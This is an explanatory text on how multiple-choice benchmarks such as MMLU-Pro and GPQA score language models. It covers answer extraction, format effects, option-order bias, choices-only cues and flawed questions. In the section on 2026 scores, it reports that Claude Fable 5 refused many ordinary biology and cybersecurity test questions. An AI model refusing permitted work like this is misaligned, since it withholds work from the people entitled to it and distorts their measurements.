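By mid-2024 the best models all scored between 86% and 88% on MMLU, too close together for the test to separate them. Researchers had by then written harder tests, and two of them, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, became standard. Evaluators usually let the model reason in writing on these tests before it chooses an option. Unlike in first-token scoring, a program then has to find the answer in a long reply, and the model can use the list of options while it reasons. Both can affect the score.

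### Two harder sets of questions

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro* starting from the questions in MMLU. (They are not the Wang and Ma who compared first tokens with written replies.) They ran eight small models on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four models answered correctly, 42% of the total. They then added problems from a science website and two collections of university-level problems. The finished set has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects.

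GPT-4-Turbo wrote most of the distractors. It added up to six to each MMLU question, which already had three, and wrote all of them for the added problems. Because a model asked for wrong answers will sometimes write a correct one, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro flag suspicious options for human experts to check. They found 1,953 cases among the MMLU questions alone in which a distractor was correct. With the flawed options removed, 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options. The average is 9.47, so random guessing would score about 11%.

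As with ARC's Challenge set, "hard" partly means hard for the programs that did the filtering. Gemma 7B was one of the eight models used to filter the questions, which partly explains its low score on MMLU-Pro.

GPQA stands for "Google-Proof Q&A". Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, which are meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that highly skilled, well-resourced people from outside the field got 34% right. With four options per question, that is 12% after correction for guessing. The same survey estimates the questions' objectivity at 74%, based on expert assessments, so experts may disagree about some of the answers. Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions, so each question is worth about half a percentage point.

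### What written reasoning adds

In one school mathematics problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and the model has to work out her pay for a 45-hour week. A written solution first calculates the overtime rate of $12 an hour, then the $60 she earns for five hours of overtime, and adds her $400 of regular pay to get $460. Each figure the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can use the $12 when it calculates the $60.

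First-token scoring allows the model only one pass through its layers before it gives a letter. The model may manage a few steps in that pass, but it has the same number of layers for a ten-step problem as for a one-step problem. A correct letter also doesn't show whether the model calculated the answer, remembered it or guessed. Both high and low first-token scores are therefore poor evidence about multi-step reasoning.

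Wang and colleagues tested five models with and without written reasoning:

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning first | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7 | 86.5 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
| Phi-3 medium | 78.0 | 79.4 | 47.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 62.7 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 66.0 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 33.7 |

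The introduction to the MMLU-Pro paper says that reasoning hurts models on MMLU, but the paper's results are more mixed. Reasoning lowered the scores of the two small base models by almost four points and changed the other three scores by 1.5 points or less. On MMLU-Pro it raised all five scores, including GPT-4o's by 19 points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning than MMLU. That is plausible, since many of the added problems involve long calculations. Experts who reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to arithmetic. But a model that sees ten options while it reasons can also rule out distractors or test the options one by one. The options were visible in both conditions, so the comparison can't show how much of the 19 points came from solving the problem and how much from eliminating or testing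 options.

### Finding the answer in the reply

For MMLU-Pro, answer extraction works like this:

1. The instructions and the solved examples show the closing words the reply should use, such as "the answer is (C)".
2. A program searches the reply for those words followed by a letter from A to J.
3. If it finds nothing, it tries a second pattern, such as "Answer: C".
4. If that fails too, it picks one of the options at random.

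The last step, picking an answer at random, is unusual. Other evaluators mark an unreadable reply as wrong or have a second model read it. The random pick adds about one point to the score of a model that gives unreadable replies to 10% of the questions.

A pattern can also find the wrong letter. If a reply were "One might think the answer is B, but that ignores friction, so the answer is C," a program that takes the first match would record B. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) extracts answers in two ways. The strict rule accepts an answer only in the required form, for example at the end of the reply, while the flexible rule accepts it anywhere. A large gap between the two scores suggests that a model often gives the right answer in the wrong format.

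The same replies can get very different scores depending on how the answers are extracted. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt rescored some saved replies from Llama 3 8B on a task that required joining the last letters of four names. Accuracy was 35% when a strict pattern extracted the answers, 57% when Claude 3 Haiku did, and 61% with a looser set of patterns. The strict pattern had rejected replies such as "The answer is AAA R." Kurt wrote the looser patterns after looking at what the strict one had missed, so they might do less well on other replies.

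### When the readers disagree

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) checked answer-extraction methods against human readers. The study used four kinds of prompt to test eight instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions from OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions that experts had reviewed. Four people then read 1,000 of the MMLU-Redux replies and noted which option the model had chosen, or that the reply contained no valid answer.

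The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as the correction for guessing:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The table gives kappa times 100. xFinder is a language model trained to extract answers, and these are the results for its larger version.

| Agreement with human readers | Patterns | First token | xFinder | Between people |
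|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 90.7 | 74.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Model told to reason first | 84.3 | – | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Answer format demanded | 97.9 | 94.1 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Five solved examples | 97.3 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

The automatic readers did worst on replies with reasoning, though people could still read these without much trouble. With pattern matching, the models averaged 57.6% on MMLU-Redux when they reasoned first and 57.7% when the prompt demanded a fixed answer format, so reasoning appeared not to help. But pattern matching had found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned replies. With xFinder, the averages were 60.3% with reasoning and 58.0% with the fixed format. Reasoning then raised scores by 3.6 points in science and mathematics subjects and did not raise them in the humanities.

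Some replies contradict themselves. One model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which was the correct option, A, but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers recorded no valid answer in such cases, while xFinder tended to accept a letter. To test this at larger scale, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash change the final answer in real replies so that it contradicted the reasoning. The larger xFinder flagged only 1.9% of 1,000 such replies, and only 10.9% of 1,000 replies that argued for several options at once.

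I think accepting the final letter can be reasonable, just as a teacher marking an exam would count the circled letter whatever the notes in the margin said. But the examiner should choose one rule and state it, because a model whose reasoning concludes Europe but who writes B has a different problem from one whose reasoning concludes that the figurines come from Africa.

xFinder's other fault is harder to defend. When a reply settled on no option, xFinder sometimes answered the question itself. With one such set of replies on OpenBookQA, the larger version supplied a letter 49.8% of the time, and 76.7% of those letters were correct. The model being tested would get credit for what the reader knew.

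Molfese and colleagues tested only small models, and extraction errors are probably less common in large ones. Of the GPT-4o mistakes checked on MMLU-Pro, 5% were replies that selected no option and 1% were extraction errors. Together, these account for less than two percentage points of its overall score.

### Whether a strict format harms the answer

Demanding a fixed format makes replies easier to read, but it might also make them worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Let Me Speak Freely?* with JSON, a notation that puts each piece of data in a named field, such as "reason" or "answer". On GSM8K, the collection that includes the problem about Eliza's overtime, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% in free text and 23.4% when the prompt specified the JSON fields. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.1% to 48.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash hardly changed. On the tasks closest to a multiple-choice test,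 which asked for a choice from a fixed list, such as one of 49 diagnoses, the strictest JSON setting often did as well as free text or better.

The paper contains evidence that JSON was only part of the cause. In the strictest setting, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply to the last-letter task put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before reasoning. On GSM8K, 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies had parsing errors, which may account for much of its drop in score. Tam and colleagues argue that such errors are not the main explanation in general, because Llama 3 8B lost 38 points on the last-letter task with almost no parsing errors.

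Kurt, whose company .txt makes software for structured output, attributes the loss to the prompts. One JSON prompt for Llama 3 8B told the model to use "the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming the fields. With a better prompt and a solved example, Kurt got 77% on the last-letter task with the format enforced and 73% without enforcement. The test has only 150 questions, so the four-point difference could easily be chance, but the rerun shows that a large loss is avoidable.

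Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, found another cause. Google's software sorted the fields alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". After Castillo renamed the answer field "solution" and improved the prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 93.0% on GSM8K with enforced JSON, compared with 47.8% in the original study. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, enforced JSON still scored lower than free text, at 86.2% against 97.2%.

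An examiner can ask for a format in the prompt or enforce it by blocking every token that would break it, which is called constrained decoding. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately. In six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it accounted for 1.6. Letting the models answer freely and then reformat their answers recovered most of the loss. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing when the prompt only asked for the format. On GPQA Diamond, only 7 of 48 comparisons for the open models were statistically significant, though a test with 198 questions would miss small effects. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found that format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

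Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a proof that blocking tokens can't by itself lower expected accuracy. If the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the format permits the right answer, then

P(right answer, constrained) = P(right answer) / Z

At each token of the right answer, the permitted tokens have some share of the total probability, and Z is the product of those shares. Z is at most 1, so the constrained probability is at least as high as the original.

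In the Berners-Lee example, allowing only letters raises the probability of the correct letter, C, from 0.006 to 0.006 / 0.02 = 0.30, where 0.02 is the total for all four letters. But it also blocks the correct answer that the model would otherwise have written out in full. The proof ignores that loss because it counts only answers in the required format. It also doesn't apply to a constraint that stops the model from reasoning. In experiments with matching prompts, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding did as well as free decoding or better. The safest arrangement for a multiple-choice test is therefore to leave the reasoning free and restrict only the final line.

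### What a demanded letter tests

When a program marks unreadable replies as wrong, the score is the share of replies that are both correct and readable. Suppose one model gets 80% of the questions right but uses the required format only 90% of the time, regardless of the question. It scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%. Another model that gets 72% right and always follows the format has the same score. Publishing the share of unreadable replies with the score would let readers tell the two models apart.

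A multiple-choice benchmark is also a weak test of instruction-following, because it repeats the same easy instruction thousands of times. A model could end all 12,032 MMLU-Pro replies with a proper letter and still ignore a word limit in another task. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, was designed to test instruction-following in general, and only some of its instructions are about format.

### Reasoning from the options

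Suppose a question asks which number x satisfies x³ − 2x = 21 and offers 2, 3, 4 and 5. A test-taker can find the answer by trying the options instead of solving the equation, because 3 gives 27 − 6 = 21. This is real reasoning, but it depends on having the list of options.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain in this way. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Some were reasoning models, which have been trained to write out their reasoning before every answer. In one condition the model saw only the question and wrote its own answer, and in another it saw the options before it began to reason. The researchers define exploitation as

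E = (accuracy with options − 1/k) − accuracy without options × (k − 1)/k

If a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without them, E is 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. A model that could produce 60% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score 70% with options, so the other 20 points must come from something besides guessing.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options, and the gap was larger for reasoning models. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without options. Working out a slightly wrong answer and choosing the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

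The gaps are probably too large, because a program graded the free answers by fixed rules. It could check whether two numbers or formulas were equal, but it could mark a correct answer wrong if the wording differed from the reference answer. The researchers removed questions whose reference answers the program couldn't handle, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

In a third condition, which partly avoids the grading, the model reasoned about the question alone, then saw the options and had to name a letter immediately. It got credit if either its free answer or its letter was right. The researchers also subtracted the score each model could get from the options without the question, which is above chance even on MMLU-Pro. All but one of the models tested this way still did better when they could see the options while reasoning.

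The third condition works only for models that can answer without reasoning. Qwen3 models can turn off reasoning for the last step, and they gained more from visible options than any non-reasoning model did. Most other reasoning models resume reasoning as soon as they see the options, so the evidence for them comes mainly from the comparison with free answers.

Raman and colleagues also replaced the correct option in some questions with "No other option is correct". DeepSeek R1 70B chose this option in only 58% of the cases where it was right. In the rest it chose a distractor, even though its reasoning should have led to an answer that wasn't listed.

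The researchers recommend hiding the options until the model has finished reasoning, and reporting the reasoning and the selection separately. Published scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA normally include the advantage of seeing the options while reasoning.

### Scores in 2026

GPQA Diamond still appears in leading developers' results. Vellum, a software company, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0%. The personal wiki jc-aiwiki lists a score of 94.1% in its summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and describes the test as "saturated". The two scores differ by about four of the 198 questions, and each has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so the test can no longer rank these models.

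Refusals can make a much larger difference. When Vals AI, an independent tester, ran Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model refused many questions, especially in biology and cybersecurity, and Vals AI passed these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, gives the GPQA Diamond score as 93.18% with the older model's answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as wrong. The older model must therefore have answered about 38% of all the questions correctly. As with Llama 2 7B's refusals on MMLU, the lower score is a poor measure of what the model knows.

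Vals AI's June tests also included MMLU-Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, however, opens with computer use, software engineering and research mathematics, and the first scores it gives are not from multiple-choice tests. This shows a change of emphasis, but it does not show that OpenAI has dropped any particular test, because the full results may include tests missing from the opening.

Reports on open models show a similar shift. Sassella and colleagues list the benchmarks used in four of them. The report on DeepSeekMoE, a model from January 2024, included ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. The report on Qwen3, from April 2025, included GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux instead.

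## Moving the options and hiding the question

A model that can answer a question should pick the right option wherever it appears in the list, and a model given only the options should score at chance. Many models fail both tests. Moving all the right answers to one letter has changed an MMLU score by more than 17 points, and a small model trained only on the options reached 93% on one benchmark. Ordinary scores are probably off by much less, because both experiments test an extreme case.

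### Moving the right answers

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. One experiment rearranged the options so that the right answer to every MMLU question had the same letter. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| MMLU accuracy (%) | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
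|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA-30B normally scores 14 points lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but with every right answer at A it scores higher.

The scores change because each model favours certain letters. On 1,000 questions with equal numbers of A, B, C and D answers, LLaMA-30B picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. In an ordinary test the effects mostly cancel out, since the model gains on questions whose answer is A and loses on those whose answer is D. LLaMA-30B's scores in the four rearranged tests average 53.4%, almost the same as its normal score.

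Even models of one family trained on the same text favour different letters, so the cause can't simply be that one letter is more common in the training data. A given model tends to favour the same letters across subjects. Including five solved examples in the prompt usually weakens the preference, but it can also change which letters the model favours. LLaMA-30B avoided C without examples and favoured it with them.

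### The letter or the position

In a normal list A always comes first, so a model that often picks A may be biased toward the letter or the position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two biases by changing the prompt. In one version they shuffled the letters, so a list might run B, D, A, C. In another they removed the letters and took the text of an option as the answer.

The measure of bias was the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across four groups of questions, those whose right answer was A, B, C or D. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the normal prompt, 5.1 with the letters shuffled and 1.0 without letters. The model's bias was therefore mostly towards certain letters, whatever their position.

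The evidence from the other 19 models is harder to interpret because removing the letters also meant changing the scoring method. The researchers had to compare the probabilities of the options' texts, divided by length. Favouritism fell by 6.4 points on average but rose slightly for two Llama 2 models. Some preference for position seems to remain, and it varies with the model and the test. Removing the letters also lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.1 points on average when the prompt had no solved examples.

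In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) measured which answer letter models prefer when there is no question. Their prompt listed four options that all read "choice" and asked for the best one, with the letters in each of the 24 possible orders. All five models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, favoured A regardless of its position. GPT-2 also picked A on nearly every real question, and its MMLU score of 23.1% matches the share of questions whose answer is A. Zheng and colleagues had found no letter that all their models preferred, but they used other models and a different prompt.

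Moore and colleagues then made four versions of MMLU, each with a different letter that is never the right answer. A model's final score is the lowest of its four results. GPT-2 fell to 0.7%, Mistral from 39.3% to 27.3%, and Llama 3 only from 57.4% to 56.0%. This rule sharply lowers the score of a model like Mistral. If it picks A whenever it is unsure, all its guesses are wrong in the version without A answers, while a model that spreads its guesses evenly across the letters still gets some right.

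### Correcting for the preference

The most reliable correction is to ask each question with its options in several orders and average the probabilities for each option. For a question with four options, four rotations put every option under every letter once. On MMLU, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.9 points across the 20 models but took four times as much computation.

Zheng and colleagues propose a cheaper method called PriDe. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two things, up to a scaling factor:

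P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option beside it

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in all four rotations.
2. For each letter, average the log-probability over the rotations. Every letter has stood beside every option once, so the options contribute the same amount to each average. Any difference between the averages must come from the letters.
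3. Convert these averages into probabilities that add up to 1, and average them over the sample. The result is the model's letter preference.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by the model's preference for that letter, and pick the highest result.

Suppose a question asks what the Earth's core is mostly made of, and the options are iron and basalt. With iron at A and basalt at B, the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. With the options swapped, it gives each letter 0.5. Averaging the logarithms of each letter's probabilities is the same as taking their geometric mean, which is √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63 for A and √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.32 for B. Scaled to add up to 1, the preference is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Dividing each option's probability by the preference for its letter gives 1.2 for iron and 0.6 for basalt in the first order, and 1.5 and 0.75 in the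 second. Iron is now twice as probable as basalt in both orders.

With a 5% sample, PriDe needs only 15% more runs than a normal test, because the sampled questions take four runs each and the rest take one. It raised MMLU accuracy by 1.2 points on average. It mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to the model's second choice. PriDe assumes a model has the same preference on every question, which doesn't suit every model. For Llama 2 70B, favouritism rose from 4.1 to 5.7 points.

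Prompting helped less. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and to consider them without bias, its bias score rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1. Having it reason in writing before answering lowered the score to 4.5. These experiments mostly measured the first token. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues found that some chat models' written answers are more consistent than their first-token answers.

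### The best and worst orders

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, looked for the option orders that raised and lowered a model's score most. GPT-4 scored 57% on MMLU's abstract algebra questions with the options in their normal order, 80% with the best orders and 27% with the worst. InstructGPT ranged from about 25% to 99% on a set of three-option logic puzzles.

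No real test would produce such swings, because the researchers used the answer key to choose the order of the options. A model that always picks A would score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the order chosen. The gap is better read as the share of questions on which the order determines whether the model is right.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that order matters when a model is uncertain between two options. One question that both models had difficulty with asks what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, with "overpriced" and "expensive" among the options. The gap was also larger on tests where the models made more mistakes, which fits this explanation.

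In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found that minor changes to tests such as MMLU moved models by up to eight places in the rankings. The changes included reordering the options and using a different method to select the answer, so reordering alone may have a smaller effect.

### Order effects in newer models

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 are much steadier when the options are shuffled. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a test of eight models on 1,037 questions from the US law school entrance exam. Shuffling changed the outcome on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for frontier models such as GPT-5, and on 25% to 30% for small models. Right answers became wrong about as often as wrong ones became right, so accuracy hardly changed for any model. Some of these changes may come from randomness in the replies rather than the order of the options.

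In *Maya a1* (2026), rotating the options changed Gemma 4 31B's answers on about three of 246 short classification items. But the model answered more than 96% of the items correctly, and option order should matter most on questions that are hard for the model.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) covers harder material, multiple-choice questions about videos. Phi-3.5, a small model, chose the first of six options about 4 percentage points more often than that option was correct, and the last about 8 points less often. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear preference for the first option but still chose the last less often than that option was correct.

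Option order is now a minor source of error for leading models. It still matters for small models and for comparisons where scores differ by only a point or two. The cause of order effects inside the model is less well understood. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of correction methods, measures these effects without examining the model's internals and does not establish their cause.

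### Answering without the question

Reordering the options doesn't remove clues in their wording. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models answered 400 legal questions from the options alone. The researchers put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn, and the average scores stayed within about two points of those for the original order.

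Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Artifacts or Abduction*. They tested four models, including Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. Each prompt contained solved examples with the questions deleted, followed by a new set of options. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was significantly higher than a model could get by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. Llama 2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above that baseline.

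The researchers tested three explanations. One was that the models had memorised the tests. To check this, they showed the question but made the options useless, for example by printing the right answer four times or leaving all four blank. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could then do well, and none did. This rules out memory of the exact question with its correct letter, though a model could still have remembered the wording of the right answer.

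The second explanation is that some options look right or wrong on their own. The researchers gave the models each option alone, without the question, and asked whether it was true or false. If a model marked m options as true and the right one was among them, it scored 1/m. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when given all the options together, so they must have been comparing options. But Mixtral and the small model Phi-2 did better with single options on HellaSwag.

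The third explanation is that a model can guess the question from the options. One ARC item offers a glass bottle, a metal can, a plastic bottle and an apple core. Mixtral guessed that the question was which is most likely to be biodegradable, and picked the apple core. The real question was which would decay fastest if thrown away. The researchers checked 50 cases in which Llama 2 had invented a question and then picked the right option. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original.

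Models were about as accurate when asked to guess the question from the options before answering as when simply given the options. But the two methods often succeeded on different items, with an average kappa of 0.32. Guessing the question therefore explains part of how models answer without seeing it, and cues in the options probably explain some of the rest.

### A model trained on the options

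Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. They trained it on a benchmark's own training set if there was one. Otherwise, they trained it on half of the test set and measured accuracy on the other half.

| Options only, after training (%) | Chance level | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
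| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |

SuperGPQA is a larger set of questions modelled on GPQA and written with the help of language models. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. Its makers chose this subset partly because models did worse on it without the question. With the question hidden, prompted models did score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model scored even higher.

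The trained model scored higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has more options, which should make guessing harder. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the distractors that a language model wrote for MMLU-Pro. Those distractors may differ in style from answers that people wrote for exams, and a classifier can learn the difference from thousands of examples.

One cue is the "odd one out". Someone writing distractors may word one mistaken idea in several ways, or take all the distractors from one category, so the right answer stands apart from the rest. In the original TruthfulQA, picking the odd one out gave high accuracy without reading the question. Its makers responded with a version that has only one distractor, which leaves no group to stand apart from. The trained model still got 83% on it, so it must have found other cues.

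Familiarity is another cue. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, a guesser might choose Paris because it is the best known. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested this on university and school science questions. For each question, they retrieved Wikipedia passages related to the options as a group and found which option most of the passages resembled. Always choosing that option scored up to 9 points above random guessing.

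The figures in the table show how well a model trained for the task can separate right options from wrong ones, and a better classifier might score higher. They don't show how an ordinary model performs. Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, which is more than twice the chance level but far below the 41% with training.

### Whether models use the cues

A model that could guess an answer from the options alone may still use the question when it is given both. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models rely on the options in that case. They built pairs of questions with the same two options but different answers, such as "the sun" for one question and "the rain" for the other. A model that looks only at the options will choose the same one both times and get exactly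 half of the answers right.

The researchers found the pairs by searching 7,611 questions from six benchmarks, including ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA. They matched two questions when the right answer to each meant roughly the same as a distractor in the other. This gave them 820 questions with plausible distractors, so they didn't need to write new ones.

They then ranked 12 models on the original questions and on the pairs. The rankings hardly changed, although any model that owed its high rank to cues in the options should have dropped. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 with five solved examples and 0.91 with ten. Ranking 12 models involves 66 comparisons between two models, so a tau of 0.88 means that about four of them were reversed.

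This is good evidence that cues did not determine the rankings of those models on those benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that cues did not affect the scores, because the rankings would also stay the same if cues had raised every score by a similar amount. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and the test did not include MMLU-Pro, where the cues seem stronger.

### Finding flawed and leaked questions

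Two tools from 2026 look for bad questions one at a time. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, use language models to check each question for three kinds of flaw:

- **Leaks:** A program searches Google for the question and its right answer, and GPT-5 judges whether the item appears in the results.
- **Shortcuts:** Three large models try to answer from the options and also guess the question. The tool flags the item if they get the answer right but the question wrong.
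- **Writing errors:** The models check the item against 19 rules that teachers use, such as having only one right answer and avoiding vague wording.

The tool searched for up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks and found 47% of the TruthfulQA sample and 45% of the MMLU sample online. On MMLU, ten recent models averaged 85% on the leaked questions and 75% on the others. The models may have memorized the leaked questions, but questions that circulate as study aids may also be easier. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, the models did slightly worse on the leaked questions.

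The shortcut check suggests a smaller problem than choices-only accuracy does. Large models could answer 83% of the TruthfulQA items from the options alone (the match with the table's figure is a coincidence), but the tool flagged only 6% as having shortcuts, because the models had usually guessed the question too. The researchers consider this harmless, since the model then answers the intended question. But nearly half of TruthfulQA is online, so a model may have remembered some of those questions from its training text.

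Writing errors had the clearest effect on rankings. Removing leaked questions or those with shortcuts did not change the order of the ten models. When the researchers removed questions that broke two or more writing rules, Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first.

Efforts to repair a benchmark can also add errors. The tool flagged 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions for having a distractor that is also correct. One MMLU-Pro question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer is "zero", but one added distractor is "does not change". These percentages are estimates, because the tool's judgements matched human labels 82% of the time for shortcuts and 71% for leaks.

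Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, use the probabilities that models give to the options to look for flawed questions. They describe each question by the probability of the top option and by how evenly the rest is spread over the other options. If a model gives one option 0.70 and the other three 0.10 each, the rest is spread evenly. If it gives one option 0.70 and another 0.30, only one distractor is competing. Plotting all the questions shows how benchmarks differ. ARC, for example, has many questions on which models are almost certain. But models hardly agree on which questions have an even spread, so evenness can't identify bad questions.

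To find those, Song and Park replaced the distractors with names of cities such as Paris, Seoul and Tokyo. The right answer should then be obvious, and three small models got about 99% of 4,000 questions right. The researchers read 30 that the models still got wrong and found that the city names caused the problem in 21 of them. For example, one question asks which option is not part of an atom, so Paris is also a correct answer.

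The other nine looked really flawed, and three of them had a wrong answer key. One MMLU question asks for a biotic factor, meaning a living one, that could affect a population's growth. The key gives the destruction of the ozone layer, although another option is a sudden reduction in the animal food resource. In another question, about the chance of rolling a three with one die, a spreadsheet had turned the fractions into dates, so the right answer, 1/6, appears as "6-Jan".

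The method is precise but misses most errors. Experts found nine flawed questions in a sample of 373 from MMLU. The method flagged two of these and no others. Adding a language model that checks for unclear wording raised the total to four of the nine, but with seven false alarms.

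## The same questions without the options

Asking a model the same questions without the options is the most direct test of whether it can produce the answers it picks. Scores nearly always fall, by a few points to about 45 points. Part of the fall comes from losing lucky guesses, and part from questions that can't be answered properly without the options, so the raw difference overstates how much the model depended on them.

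### ARC as a direct-answer test

The Allen Institute for AI published a version of ARC without options in 2021, called ARC-DA (for "direct answer"). Bhakthavatsalam, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?*, describe how they reduced ARC's 7,787 questions to 2,985:

1. A program removed questions containing phrases such as "which of" or "below", because these usually make no sense without a list. About half of the questions went at this step.
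2. Five online workers answered each remaining question. It stayed only if at least two of them gave an answer and at least two answers had a meaningful word in common. This removed about another tenth.
3. Reviewers at the institute rejected questions that were still too open, such as "Name an insect", reworded others, and corrected the lists of accepted answers.

In all, 62% of the questions were removed. One of them asked what best describes skin, which has an obvious answer if the options are stiff, flexible, brittle and hard, but dozens of good answers without them. Some of the remaining questions became easier. "Many animals depend on plants for what?" can be answered with "food" as well as "shelter", although only "shelter" was among the original options.

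The researchers fine-tuned UnifiedQA, the model that had led the first MMLU table, on both versions of ARC. One of them then graded its open-ended answers to 338 development questions, giving partial credit for imperfect ones. It scored 78.7%, or 85.9% when given sentences retrieved from a science corpus. The researchers called these scores roughly comparable to the 86.8% and 92.6% on the original multiple-choice questions. Correcting for guessing lowers the multiple-choice scores to about 82% and 90%, which leaves a gap of about 4 points. The standard error on 338 questions is about 2 points.

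The choice of grader mattered more than the format. On the test questions, the better version of the system scored 81% when online workers graded it and 61.4% when graded by a formula that counts overlapping words. That formula would give full marks to "from solid to liquid" when the right answer is "from liquid to solid". The workers' ratings were also flawed, since the researchers estimated that even perfect answers would get only about 90%.

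Training on the open-ended questions also seemed to improve performance on the original test. The system trained on both versions scored 81.4% on ARC-Challenge with the options shown, a record at the time.

### Selecting, checking and generating

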